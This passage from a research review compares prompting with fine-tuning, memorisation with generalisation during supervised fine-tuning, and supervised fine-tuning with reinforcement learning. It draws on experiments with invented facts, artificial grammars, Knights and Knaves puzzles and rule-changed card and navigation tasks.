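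The held-out categories were hard for both methods. The articles gave only one fact about each, its parent category, and the model had to infer the rest from what it knew about the parent. Prompting may have been at a further disadvantage because that fact may sometimes have been left out of the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues included only about one in eight of the articles, since the model handled longer prompts worse.

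On some tests, including the hierarchy's syllogisms, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the facts in its prompt than after plain fine-tuning.

### Training on inferences drawn in context

If a model can draw an inference from text in its prompt but not from its weights, a developer can have it draw the inference first and then train it on the result. Lampinen and colleagues did this in four steps:

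1. They gave the model one sentence at a time and asked for rephrasings and reversals that follow from that sentence alone. The instructions included examples, such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips".
2. They put the whole training set into the prompt, picked out one document, and asked for every consequence of that document in the light of the others. This produced conclusions that no single document contained.
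3. They added all this new text to the original training data, and made each sentence a separate training example.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the enlarged set. At test time the prompt held only the question.

If a document states a fact and then rephrases it, the model can predict the second sentence from the first, so it learns little from the second. Step 3 separates the sentences so that the model has to predict each one without that help. Plain fine-tuning sometimes did worse when the researchers split documents this way, so they left the hierarchy's articles whole for plain fine-tuning.

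The enlarged training set raised accuracy on the reversed celebrity questions to about the level reached with the information in the prompt. On the nonsense datasets it often did better than the prompt, and it helped the smaller model too. It also improved answers to rephrased versions of facts already in the training data. Every added sentence followed from the original ones, so the extra computation made their implications explicit without adding outside information.

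It is less clear that such training makes a model reason, because once "abmes include gruds" is in the training data, the model can answer the reversal question by recalling that sentence. Chaudhry and colleagues tested this by teaching a model two hierarchies and adding inferences for only one. On the other hierarchy, the model did no better than after plain fine-tuning, so it had learned the added conclusions but not how to draw similar ones itself.

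Chaudhry and colleagues then trained the model to write out its reasoning. They first taught it the facts of both hierarchies by SFT. Next, a separate Gemini model wrote example chains of thought, in which it recalled relevant facts, asked itself questions, and proposed and checked possible answers. The researchers showed this second model the right answers, discarded any chain that failed to reach them, and fine-tuned the first model on the rest. Finally, they used RL to reward correct answers. Both the example chains and the RL covered only the first hierarchy.

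This training carried over to the second hierarchy, where the model did about as well as on the first. On the first hierarchy's syllogisms, it came close to a model with all the facts in its prompt. Chaudhry and colleagues also gave RL to the models that answered without written reasoning, so RL alone does not explain the gain. One explanation is that the model uses its chain of thought to copy facts from its weights into the text, where it can combine them as if they had been in the prompt.

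Strict reversals, which can't be answered any other way, were the exception. The fine-tuned model scored well below what it achieved with the same information in the prompt. It could propose a name, recall that person's description and compare it with the one in the question, but these checks were unreliable. A chain of thought can combine facts only after the model has retrieved them, and the model still doesn't retrieve the right name when given a description.

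Adding inferences to the training data is still useful for a developer who knows in advance which facts matter, and it beat the written reasoning on strict reversals in the first hierarchy. But the developer has to repeat the work for each new body of facts.

### Artificial grammars

Ghosh and colleagues reached a different result with strings of meaningless symbols. Their grammars start from one placeholder and replace it with others, level by level, until only symbols remain. At the lowest level, one placeholder becomes either "3 1" or "1 2 3", with equal probability. The model is given finished strings and must learn the rules from them.

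Ghosh and colleagues set three conditions for a fair comparison. First, the task must have an exact definition and need no instructions, because models can interpret instructions differently. Second, prompting and fine-tuning must use the same data, each at its best settings. For fine-tuning, they used the best point within 50 passes over the training data. For prompting, they used the best number of repetitions of the examples, and showing them once worked best. Third, the score must measure the same thing for both methods.

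The last condition rules out the obvious measure, the probability a model assigns to new grammatical strings, because these raw probabilities are not comparable between the two methods. They can also mislead, since a model learning a grammar also starts to assign higher probabilities to slightly ungrammatical strings. Comparing grammatical strings with near misses avoids both problems. Ghosh and colleagues made the near misses by adding, removing or replacing one symbol. Their score, the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical string ranks above a randomly chosen near miss. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

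The experiments covered 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, and used between 1 and 1,024 training strings. On new strings from the same grammar, fine-tuning scored higher than prompting in most models, and its lead tended to grow with the number of training strings. With 512 training strings, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. Prompting results varied much more. With up to 32 strings, the most that every model could fit in its prompt, model-family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. In a few models, including Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, prompting came close to fine-tuning.

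The choice of symbols also mattered more for prompting. The researchers kept the rules the same but replaced the digits with letters, or with tokens that were rare in the models' original training data. When prompted, Qwen-2.5-7B did worst with the rare tokens, while fine-tuning worked well with all three sets of symbols. This fits what Lampinen and colleagues saw when they gave the celebrities nonsense names. There too, the prompted model did worse with unfamiliar material, even though the abstract problem was the same.

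For the out-of-distribution test, Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules of the grammar, for example by replacing "1 2 3" with "1 3 2". The two methods tied, and both did well only on the grammar with a single change. The tie is limited evidence about reasoning, because nothing in the training strings implies that "1 3 2" is now correct. Even a model that had learned the original rules perfectly would have no basis for accepting it. The test measures how far a model extends a learned pattern to similar ones, not whether it can work out what follows from the information it has.

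### Earlier tests on English sentences

In 2023, Mosbach and colleagues examined whether fine-tuning makes models rely on shortcuts more than prompting does. They fine-tuned or prompted models with pairs of sentences to decide whether the first implied the second. They then tested the models on pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning, such as "the judge thanked the baker" and "the baker thanked the judge". A model that relies on shared words would wrongly conclude that the first sentence implies the second.

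The experiments used OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion weights, and 16 examples for each method. When the version of each fine-tuned model was chosen by its accuracy on ordinary pairs, fine-tuning beat prompting on the difficult pairs by 8 to 12 percentage points in the models with 6.7 and 13 billion weights. In the model with 30 billion weights, the two methods were within two points of each other. Larger models might learn better from prompts, but a single model of that size cannot establish a trend.

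Fine-tuning could also use more data than prompting. OPT models accept only 2,048 tokens, so 32 examples from one of the datasets did not fit in a prompt, while the larger models kept improving when fine-tuned on more examples. Current models accept far longer prompts, so this advantage has shrunk. For a 13-billion-weight model, accuracy on 50 of the difficult pairs was enough to tell which stages of training had produced a model that generalised well, a finding that is still useful in practice.

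Both methods gave inconsistent results. When its examples came from MNLI, the larger of the two datasets, the largest prompted model did well on the difficult pairs in only four of 10 runs with different examples. Ghosh and colleagues object that Mosbach and colleagues only partly met the first two conditions and did not meet the third.

### How far examples in a prompt carry

In a larger study of prompting alone, *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), de Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and two open models on nine tasks with exact answers. The tasks included deciding whether a string contains "abcabb" and whether a sequence of moves solves a maze. The prompts contained up to 100 examples. Most of the data consisted of arbitrary symbols, so the models had little chance to rely on earlier knowledge.

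Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful many users supply. The best average for finding "abcabb" was 94%, and the maximum possible was about 95% because de Wynter had deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items. The best average for checking whether one half of a string mirrors the other was 61%, compared with about 50% for guessing. For calculating the final balance in a vending machine, the best average was 16%, and more examples hardly helped.

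With enough examples, the wording of the instructions mattered little, and prompts with random words as instructions did almost as well as prompts with sensible ones. The models apparently took the task from the examples, which is a kind of learning, but de Wynter concludes that it is not robust. Accuracy fell when the test data came from the same task but had different statistics from the examples. It fell most steeply with chain-of-thought prompts, and de Wynter suggests that the models had fixed on accidental regularities in the examples.

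That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the results support. The average drops were small, and for chain of thought they varied widely between models and tasks. De Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors. Without these errors, the particular weakness of chain of thought was hard to see, so some of it may have been a failure to follow the format. The study also excludes reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better but still have trouble when the data change.

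Simple older techniques such as decision trees beat the language models' average accuracy on about half the tasks, but this comparison is also limited because those techniques could learn from 2,000 training items, while a prompt held at most 100. Since de Wynter did not fine-tune the language models, the study cannot show whether fine-tuning would have generalised better than prompting.

### Why the results conflict

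The studies differ mainly in the task. In Lampinen and colleagues' study, models had to draw conclusions from a few stated facts. A model with those facts in its prompt can use them together, while a fine-tuned model has to retrieve each one from its weights, sometimes in the opposite direction from how it was stated in training. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, models had to learn a statistical pattern that appears only across many strings. A model can learn such a pattern gradually during fine-tuning, over repeated passes through the data.

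A smaller experiment by Lampinen and colleagues supports this reading. They invented a procedure for rewriting mathematical expressions, loosely modelled on differentiation, in which "sin" becomes "meep" and bˣ becomes xᵇ. Prompting was generally better when there were few examples, but as the number grew, fine-tuning improved steadily while prompting hardly changed. The same group therefore found that prompting worked better for facts, but that fine-tuning narrowed the gap when the task was to learn a procedure from examples. They describe these results as exploratory.

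The studies also used different models. Gemini 1.5 Flash is a commercial model trained to follow instructions and handle long prompts, while Ghosh and colleagues used open models of at most 13 billion weights without instruction training. Flash-8B's poor results with prompts suggest that size explains part of the disagreement, but not all of it. A model's ability to learn from prompts evidently depends on the task. Llama-3.1-8B was among the worst at learning grammars from a prompt, but its close relative Llama-3-8B learned faster than several larger models when Confavreux and colleagues asked it to sort pairs of numbers.

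The measure also affects how large the gap looks. Lampinen and colleagues checked which of several given answers the model assigned the highest probability, a score that has the same meaning for both methods. Chaudhry and colleagues required the model to write a complete list of correct answers. Plain fine-tuning did poorly on this harder test, even with added inferences, until they also applied RL.

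Together, these studies favour putting facts in the prompt when a capable model has to combine them, and fine-tuning when there are many examples of one stable pattern. The evidence for prompting is stronger for recent commercial models than for small open ones. None of the studies ran both kinds of task on the same wide range of models, which would be the best way to separate the effect of the task from that of the model.

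### Habits the model already has

The facts and grammars in these two lines of work were invented, so the models had no stored answer to unlearn. In the surgeon riddle, however, the old answer gets in the way. Models may combine new facts from a prompt or learn a new grammar through fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that a prompt can suppress an old answer or that fine-tuning can remove a habit. Fine-tuning on the celebrities actually created a habit.

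Some evidence suggests that tendencies from earlier training persist under prompting. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) found that models can learn truly new tasks from examples in the prompt, but that it is hard for the examples to override preferences from earlier training completely. Confavreux and colleagues found a bias towards familiar number comparisons. They also found that a model with few examples in its prompt tended to give a new pair the label of an earlier pair that shared one of its numbers.

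These habits concern how a model classifies items, and a memorised solution to a famous puzzle might be harder or easier to override. Model size may also matter. Ghosh and colleagues cite 2023 work by Wei and colleagues in which larger models were better at following examples whose labels contradicted the words' normal meanings.

A direct test would start with a model that demonstrably recites an old answer. Researchers would give it the same altered problems, either in the prompt or as training data, and then test it on other altered problems. The test would also need to include the original problems, because a model that had only learned to reject every familiar answer would get those wrong.

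## Fine-tuning experiments that measure memorising and learning together

Researchers can study whether memorising prevents learning by making a model memorise training problems and then testing it on new ones. Xie and colleagues did this in 2024 with Knights and Knaves puzzles. Their models memorised many of the training answers and often failed when a puzzle changed slightly, but they also got better at new puzzles. Later studies have looked at what affects how much models memorise and how much they learn, mainly how long the training lasts and whether the examples include written reasoning.

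### A puzzle and its altered version

In one of the two-person puzzles, Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight, meaning that they are the same kind. If Jacob is a knight, his statement is true, so Oliver is also a knight. If Jacob is a knave, his statement is false, so the two differ and Oliver is again a knight. Since Oliver is a knight in both cases, his statement is true, and Jacob is a knave.

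In the altered version, Oliver says that he and Jacob are both knights. Jacob's statement is the same and still implies that Oliver is a knight, so Jacob is now a knight as well. Only one word of the puzzle has changed, and the reasoning is the same until the last step.

A program writes the puzzles, tries every combination of knights and knaves, and keeps only puzzles with exactly one solution. An eight-person puzzle has 256 combinations, so a random guess is right about 0.4% of the time. There are about 10²⁴ possible eight-person puzzles at the difficulty Xie and colleagues used.

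### What prompting achieved

Xie and colleagues first tested 17 models without extra training. They counted an answer as correct only if it identified everyone. No model except OpenAI's o1 solved more than 70% of the two-person puzzles or 11% of the eight-person ones.

Repeated sampling helped only on the easiest puzzles. For GPT-4o-mini, a majority vote over 40 answers raised accuracy from 63% to 74% on two-person puzzles, from 42% to 43% on three-person puzzles, and from 1% to 2% on eight-person puzzles. With 100 test puzzles of each size, the last two gains are one puzzle each. Majority voting would produce this result if the model's most likely answer to the harder puzzles was seldom right.

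Xie and colleagues also tried telling five open models to think step by step, and showing them one solved puzzle, with or without its reasoning. None of these prompts improved accuracy significantly, and the models remained poor at the larger puzzles. They conclude that prompting cannot fundamentally improve performance on the hard puzzles. That is fair for the models they tested, although the more capable ones could write out reasoning without being asked, so asking for it may have changed little.

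Models trained to reason at length do much better. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a study by a different team that used the puzzles for RL, reports that DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini each solve 83% of the eight-person puzzles, while GPT-4o solves 11%. o1 scored 86% on eight-person puzzles in the first study but 20% in *Logic-RL*, perhaps because the teams used different versions or settings. Even so, models clearly can solve these puzzles by writing out steps, though asking the older models for steps was not enough to make them produce useful ones.

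### Memorising and improving at the same time

For the main experiment, Xie and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each puzzle size. They used 1,000 training puzzles per size, except for two-person puzzles, where they used 200 because so few distinct ones exist. They trained Llama3-8B for 50 passes through the puzzles, but GPT-4o-mini for only five because OpenAI charges for fine-tuning. They trained some copies on the answers alone and others on the answers plus reasoning steps written by a program.

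After fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini solved nearly all of its training puzzles. On the eight-person puzzles, memorisation scores (the share of puzzles solved in their original form but not after a change) reached about 50%. Scores were generally higher for larger puzzles, and higher for Llama3-8B than for GPT-4o-mini. They were also higher when the logic changed than when only the wording did, so the models had memorised something more abstract than the text.

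Unlike the other changes of wording, swapping "knight" and "knave" throughout, so that knaves told the truth and knights lied, cut accuracy to nearly zero. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models treated knights as honest whatever the puzzle said. But a model that repeated the original puzzle's answer would also fail, because the truthful Oliver is now a knave. The test can't separate these explanations, and the researchers treat the finding as a side result.

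The same training also improved accuracy on puzzles the models had not seen. Training on puzzles of one size generally helped on all other sizes, and longer training usually helped more. In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini trained on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, with no reasoning steps. It then solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none, and about 90% of those with four or five people. Remembering whole puzzles cannot explain this, since 10,000 is a negligible fraction of the possible puzzles.

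The memorisation score rose during training while the models became more consistent on altered puzzles. Both can happen because the score also depends on how many training puzzles a model solves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that early in training a model solves 40% of its training puzzles and fails 70% of those when they are altered. Its memorisation score is 0.40 × 0.70, or 0.28, and it solves 12% of the puzzles in both forms. Later it solves 95% and fails only half of those when they are altered. The score rises to about 0.48, and the share solved in both forms rises to about 48%.

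A model can therefore both memorise and learn during SFT. Learning a rule lowers the loss on every puzzle the rule fits, and memorising answers lowers it on the rest. A model with a high memorisation score recalls many answers, but it may also have learned rules.

### Wrong answers and the model's internals

Xie and colleagues looked for further evidence of learning by training on wrong answers. In each training puzzle they reversed the identities of a random number of people, at least one, which made the answer as a whole wrong. A model that only recited these answers would gain nothing, but Llama3-8B gradually improved on new puzzles over many passes through the training data.

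One proposed explanation is that the model learned from the identities that were still correct. This is incomplete, because the procedure reverses (N + 1)/2 of the N identities on average, which makes three out of five wrong in five-person puzzles. Llama3-8B started without any training in following instructions, so it may partly have learned what kind of answer the puzzle requires. The results for GPT-4o-mini, which already followed instructions, are consistent with this. Training it on five-person puzzles with only wrong answers didn't help and made it worse on smaller puzzles, but it still improved when no more than half of the training answers were wrong.

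The researchers also examined Llama3-8B's internal representations after answers-only training. They gave the model a puzzle followed by a claim such as "Oliver is a knight", and fitted a simple classifier to predict from each layer's output whether the claim was true. Accuracy was nearly perfect around the 14th and 15th layers. For puzzles with more people, the classifier did well only at later layers, as one would expect if the model were working through the statements.

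The near-perfect accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers tested the classifier on the same 400 claims they had used to fit it. With thousands of numbers per claim, a classifier can fit many patterns by chance. The comparison with the untrained model is better evidence. The same method usually scored below 90% on that model, so fine-tuning had made true and false claims easier to tell apart.

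### Training with and without written steps

Adding reasoning steps to the training examples generally raised accuracy on new puzzles, especially with 10,000 examples. A program generated the steps by assuming someone is a knight, checking for a contradiction and backtracking if it found one. Llama3-8B had trouble learning from these steps, which Xie and colleagues attribute to its limited capacity.

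The quality of the reasoning steps also mattered. When the researchers shuffled the steps in every training example, or replaced one step in each with a step from another puzzle, GPT-4o-mini still improved on new puzzles, but more slowly and to a lower level than with the original steps.

Larger models benefit more from long reasoning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* trained Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on 20,480 mathematics problems. One version of the data had a long chain of thought followed by a short worked solution, and another had only the short solution. It also trained the model on long chains of thought from Countdown, an arithmetic game. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests and tests of coding and science.

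| Training data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Short solutions | 82.4% | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Long reasoning and short solutions | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Long reasoning about Countdown | 91.5% | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

Training on Countdown teaches a model of this size almost no new mathematics, and the task is unrelated to coding or science. The gains probably came from habits such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach, which is hard to reconcile with the view that models only memorise during SFT. The weakest models in the study gained little or got worse. They tended to write longer answers without reasoning better, apparently copying the style of the examples.

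Writing out steps can also hurt performance. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) generated more than 23 million statements in formal logic, each with a proof that it is true or false. They fine-tuned open models either to write the proof before the verdict or to give the verdict immediately. They trained the models on statements with shorter proofs and tested them on statements that needed longer ones.

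Writing proofs generally helped when the statements were varied and had fairly short proofs, but it hurt on two narrower sets. The deepest set was based on the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two), where proofs can be extremely long. On this set, a model with seven billion weights scored up to 50 percentage points higher when trained to answer immediately, without writing a proof.

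The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary of this work for general readers, says the harm arises because long reasoning dilutes the information needed for the answer. That explanation comes from a much simpler task, in which a one-layer transformer judged whether one symbol followed from another along a chain. When the chains were twice as long, a model that answered at once had to be about twice as wide, while one that listed the symbols first had to be four times as wide. On the logic statements themselves, Tong and colleagues point to unfinished proofs, which often kept the models that reasoned first from reaching a verdict. Those models made fewer ordinary errors than the models that answered at once.

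Xie and colleagues had seen a similar failure. After training on reasoning steps for 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini sometimes got stuck on two-person puzzles, repeating that it had found no contradiction until it reached its output limit. The copy trained only on answers did not get stuck. Low accuracy after training on written steps can therefore mean that a model hasn't learned when to stop, even if its individual steps are sound.

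Tong and colleagues used only fixed proofs and supervised fine-tuning. Their results may not hold for reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning they produce themselves.

### How much repetition is too much

If memorising and learning can grow together, a developer needs to know when further training stops being useful. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, describe a stage at which accuracy no longer reveals the damage. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with worked solutions and tracked its accuracy on new problems. They also tracked its *perplexity* on the reference solutions to those problems:

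perplexity = exp( −(1/|y|) · log p(y | x) )

Here x is the problem, y is the reference solution and |y| is its length in tokens. Perplexity is 1 if the model gives every token a probability of 1, and 2 if it gives each one a probability of 0.5. Ruan and colleagues call it *over-memorisation* when a model's perplexity on new problems has become high but its accuracy remains good. The model still reaches the right answer by a route it knows, but it gives other valid routes a very low probability.

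Lowering the learning rate, which makes the changes to the weights smaller at each step, delays this state but does not prevent it. At one of the lower rates, perplexity had reached 16 after 20 passes through the data, while accuracy was still above 70%. When all the weights were trained, perplexity rose by about the third pass, earlier than with methods that train only some of them. The same pattern appeared in two other models, and in coding and science.

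To measure the downside, the experiment compared the model after three training passes with the same model after ten. One test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and added a harmless sentence to the prompt, such as a promise to work through the problem together.

| Test | After 3 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, usual prompt | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| GSM8K, with an added sentence (average of four) | 74.1% | 72.4% |
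| Six other mathematics tests (average) | 60.2% | 58.1% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would choose the model that does worse on the other two. The losses are small, as 1.7 points on GSM8K is about 22 of its 1,319 test problems. It may matter more in practice that too much training made the model's answers less varied, so drawing several and picking the best helped less.

Ruan and colleagues recommend one to four passes over the training data and offer two ways to reduce the damage from training longer. The first is to average the model's weights after the third pass with those after the tenth, which gave 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on the other tests, better than either model alone. The second is to multiply each token's loss by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so a token at 0.9 counts a tenth as much. With this change, the average on the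 other tests after ten passes was 60.9%, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fixed training at 51,200 updates and varied the number of different examples, each containing a long chain of thought. Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 points higher on hard mathematics and science problems after 128 passes through 400 examples than after one pass through 51,200. Gains from repetition levelled off at about the point where the model had memorised the examples completely, meaning it could predict every training token.

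Much of this gain came from learning to finish answers within the length limit. The model finished only 24% of its answers after one pass, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. Whether the examples had correct final answers mattered less. After 16 passes, the model scored 40.0% on one mathematics test when trained on examples with wrong final answers, and 37.3% when trained on correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers may have come from harder problems, which could be more instructive. Still, a model that improves while memorising wrong answers must be learning something other than the answers.

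The two studies' findings conflict less than their recommendations. Ruan and colleagues mostly used shorter solutions, which a model can learn to finish quickly. Three passes through their main dataset of 100,000 examples also meant training on 300,000 examples, counting repeats, about six times the total in Kopiczko and colleagues' study. Kopiczko and colleagues did not test reworded prompts, where over-memorisation would be more likely to show. More repetition also eventually hurt at least one model, Qwen3-4B, whose average accuracy peaked at 29.1% after eight passes and fell to 12.4% after 128.

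*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* supports repetition for long reasoning. With the same number of updates, eight passes through 2,500 examples led to a score of 61.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 48.0% for one pass through 20,000. Accuracy outside mathematics often fell early in training before recovering and passing its starting level, so a developer who stopped early would have concluded that SFT doesn't generalise. Performance declined broadly only when the researchers combined 16 passes with a high, constant learning rate. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes from several studies that poor generalisation after SFT may reflect poor training conditions rather than a limit of the method.

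No fixed number of passes suits every dataset. It would be safer to test the model on altered and unfamiliar problems at intervals during training, and to stop when those results get worse.

### Correcting the examples that teach shortcuts

Instead of changing the length of training, Cao and colleagues change how much each example counts. For every example, training computes a *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. Their method compares this gradient with the average gradient on a separate validation set, in which the shortcut is of no use. It looks for two warning signs:

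- The alignment A is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way and negative if they conflict, in which case learning from the example makes the model worse on the validation set.
- The concentration R is the share of the gradient's size that comes from the final answer, not the reasoning steps. A high value suggests that the model is learning what to answer without learning how to get there.

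With the settings used in the main tests, these combine into a score, S, and a weight, w:

S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

w = exp(−3S)

An example with an alignment of −0.1 and a concentration of 0.9 has a score of 0.4 + 0.4, or 0.8. Its weight is exp(−2.4), so it counts about 9% as much as a normal example.

The method also edits the gradients of suspect examples. If the final answer dominates, it halves the answer's part of the gradient. If the example's alignment with the validation gradient is below 0.3, it removes the component along the validation gradient. This makes sense when the two gradients conflict, because it stops the example from working against the validation gradient. But when alignment is weak and positive, the same rule removes a component that was helping. Cao and colleagues don't test this case separately.

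The experiments tested the method on three artificial tasks, including the task of judging whether two numbers add up to at least 10. In each, 70% of the 2,000 training examples followed a shortcut and the rest followed the true rule. On test items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, average accuracy was 19.4% after ordinary SFT and 87.9% with the new method. A majority vote over five samples from the ordinary model raised accuracy only to 23.3%. The best of the other training methods, which discards examples that are too easy for the model, reached 54.6%. Reweighting the examples alone or editing their gradients alone gave about 40%, so most of the gain depended on combining them.

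These are large gains, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The model had 3.2 million weights, about 2,500 times fewer than Llama3-8B. The method also needs a validation set free of the shortcut, here 500 examples, a quarter the size of the training set. Someone with that many good examples could train on them directly, but Cao and colleagues don't include that comparison. Some baseline results are also odd. On the addition task, ordinary SFT got 3.2% of the conflicting items right, as a model following the shortcut would, but only 77.6% of the items where the shortcut gives the right answer.

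Training took about two and a half times as long as ordinary SFT. For a large model, finding a validation set may be a harder problem than the longer training time, because developers can't easily exclude a shortcut they don't know about.

### What small models and puzzles leave unsettled

It is unclear what the models learned from answers alone. None reached 100% accuracy on new puzzles, and Xie and colleagues ask whether the models had picked up rules that work for only some puzzles. A collection of such rules could give good accuracy on new and even altered puzzles without anything like the step-by-step solution of the Oliver and Jacob puzzle. Theory gives some reason to suspect this, since a model that answers immediately can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence.

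It is also unclear why a model recalls one training puzzle but works out another. Xie and colleagues tried to predict which it would do from Llama3-8B's internal representations. On three-person puzzles, their best classifier scored 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions were better using the fine-tuned model's representations than the original model's, so the difference seems to arise partly during fine-tuning. A more reliable predictor might help developers push a model to reason through puzzles it would otherwise recall, but nobody in these studies has tried this.

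*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) still uses the puzzles because their difficulty is easy to control and they are unlikely to be in a model's original training data. The second reason has weakened since Xie and colleagues published their dataset in 2024, although their program can always generate new puzzles.

The experiments also do not show whether training can override an answer that a model memorised long before, as with the surgeon riddle. In them, fine-tuning created the memory, usually through repeated passes over at most a few thousand puzzles.

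## Comparisons of training by imitation with training by reward

SFT trains a model to imitate example answers, while RL rewards the model's own correct answers. The puzzle experiments showed that a model can memorise and learn at the same time during SFT, but they did not compare SFT with RL. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) did, and its title became the usual summary of the difference. Later studies suggest that the failure to generalise it measured after SFT is real but comes largely from the examples used for training. There is also evidence that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do.

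### A card game and a navigation task

In the card game, the model sees four playing cards and must write a formula that uses each card's number once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test. For example, with an ace (worth 1), a three, a six and a king, a correct formula under the training rule is 10 × 3 − 6 × 1. Under the test rule, the same formula with 13 in place of 10 gives 33, and a correct one is (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3.

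In the navigation task, the model follows written directions along real streets. Training used compass directions such as "northeast", and the test used relative ones such as "slightly left".

Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that reads text and images, with some SFT on each task. They then trained one copy of the resulting model with more SFT and another with RL, using the same amount of computation for each. They also tested versions of the tasks in which the model had to read the cards or the streets from images.

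| What changed in the test | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards given as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Direction words, streets described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Card values, cards shown as an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words, streets shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour (black in training, red in the test) | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
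| City (New York in training, nine cities in the test) | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The card figures are the share of games solved. The figures for the changed direction words are the share of single steps the model got right, which is much easier than getting a whole route right. When the streets were shown as images, models trained by either method completed at most 1% of the routes. The test in other cities has only 18 routes.

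The prompt stated the new rule every time. With the new direction words, the text navigation model chose the right action on 80.8% of steps before the extra SFT and on 1.3% afterwards. The extra SFT had therefore destroyed the model's ability to follow written instructions, which prompting depends on.

The evidence that reinforcement learning (RL) generalises is weaker than the evidence that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) failed. In the text version of the card game, RL added only 3.5 percentage points, and the model still lost 85% of its games. That test also changed both the rules and the arithmetic, because the new card values required calculating with numbers above 10, which had not appeared in training.

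RL also had help that SFT lacked. An automatic checker flagged the model's wrong formulas and let it try again, up to five times in the main experiments. RL improved out-of-distribution performance by about six points when the researchers allowed ten attempts, but by only about half a point when they allowed one. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that included mistakes and the checker's feedback. The model still did worse under the new rule, and they concluded that memorisation comes from the nature of SFT, not from the data. But those examples varied the mistakes and kept the same card values, so they gave the model no practice with a different rule.

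Every RL run on the card game without prior SFT failed, because the original model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker could not extract an answer. RL also failed to rescue a model that had already had far too much SFT. That model got fewer than 1% of steps right under the new navigation rule, and RL did not restore its ability to follow that rule.

### Why the model ignored the new rule

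A model that ignores a new rule in its prompt might have lost the skill the task needs, or it might still have the skill but be applying the old rule. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, separated these possibilities by giving the model a prompt with a new rule and checking its answers against both the new rule and the old one.

The experiments used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. After SFT on answers alone, Llama-3.1-8B solved 71% of card games under the training rule. When the prompt set the value of face cards to 5, it solved none, but 68% of its answers were correct by the old rule. In Sokoban, a Qwen model solved 98% of puzzles with the usual commands and none when the prompt renamed them. Graded by the old commands, it solved 93%. Both models could still do the task, but they kept following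 the original instructions.

The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss doesn't penalise a model for ignoring an instruction that is the same in every training example. If every prompt gives face cards the same value, the model can predict the example answers without reading the sentence that states that value. Lin and colleagues found that models mostly obeyed new instructions early in training and lost this ability as training went on.

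They removed the shortcut by varying the instructions. In each Sokoban example, four random words replaced "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the prompt explained what each word meant. For the card game, they trained on several sets of face-card values. They also tried adding written reasoning to the examples. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the card game.

| Training | Training rule | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
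|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT on reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| RL after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Training on varied rules taught the model to read the instruction but not to handle larger numbers, which suggests that Chu and colleagues' card test combined two separate difficulties. Written reasoning helped with both. In Sokoban with renamed commands, however, Llama solved only 21% to 43% of the puzzles after SFT on reasoning alone, compared with at least 95% when the training examples also varied the commands.

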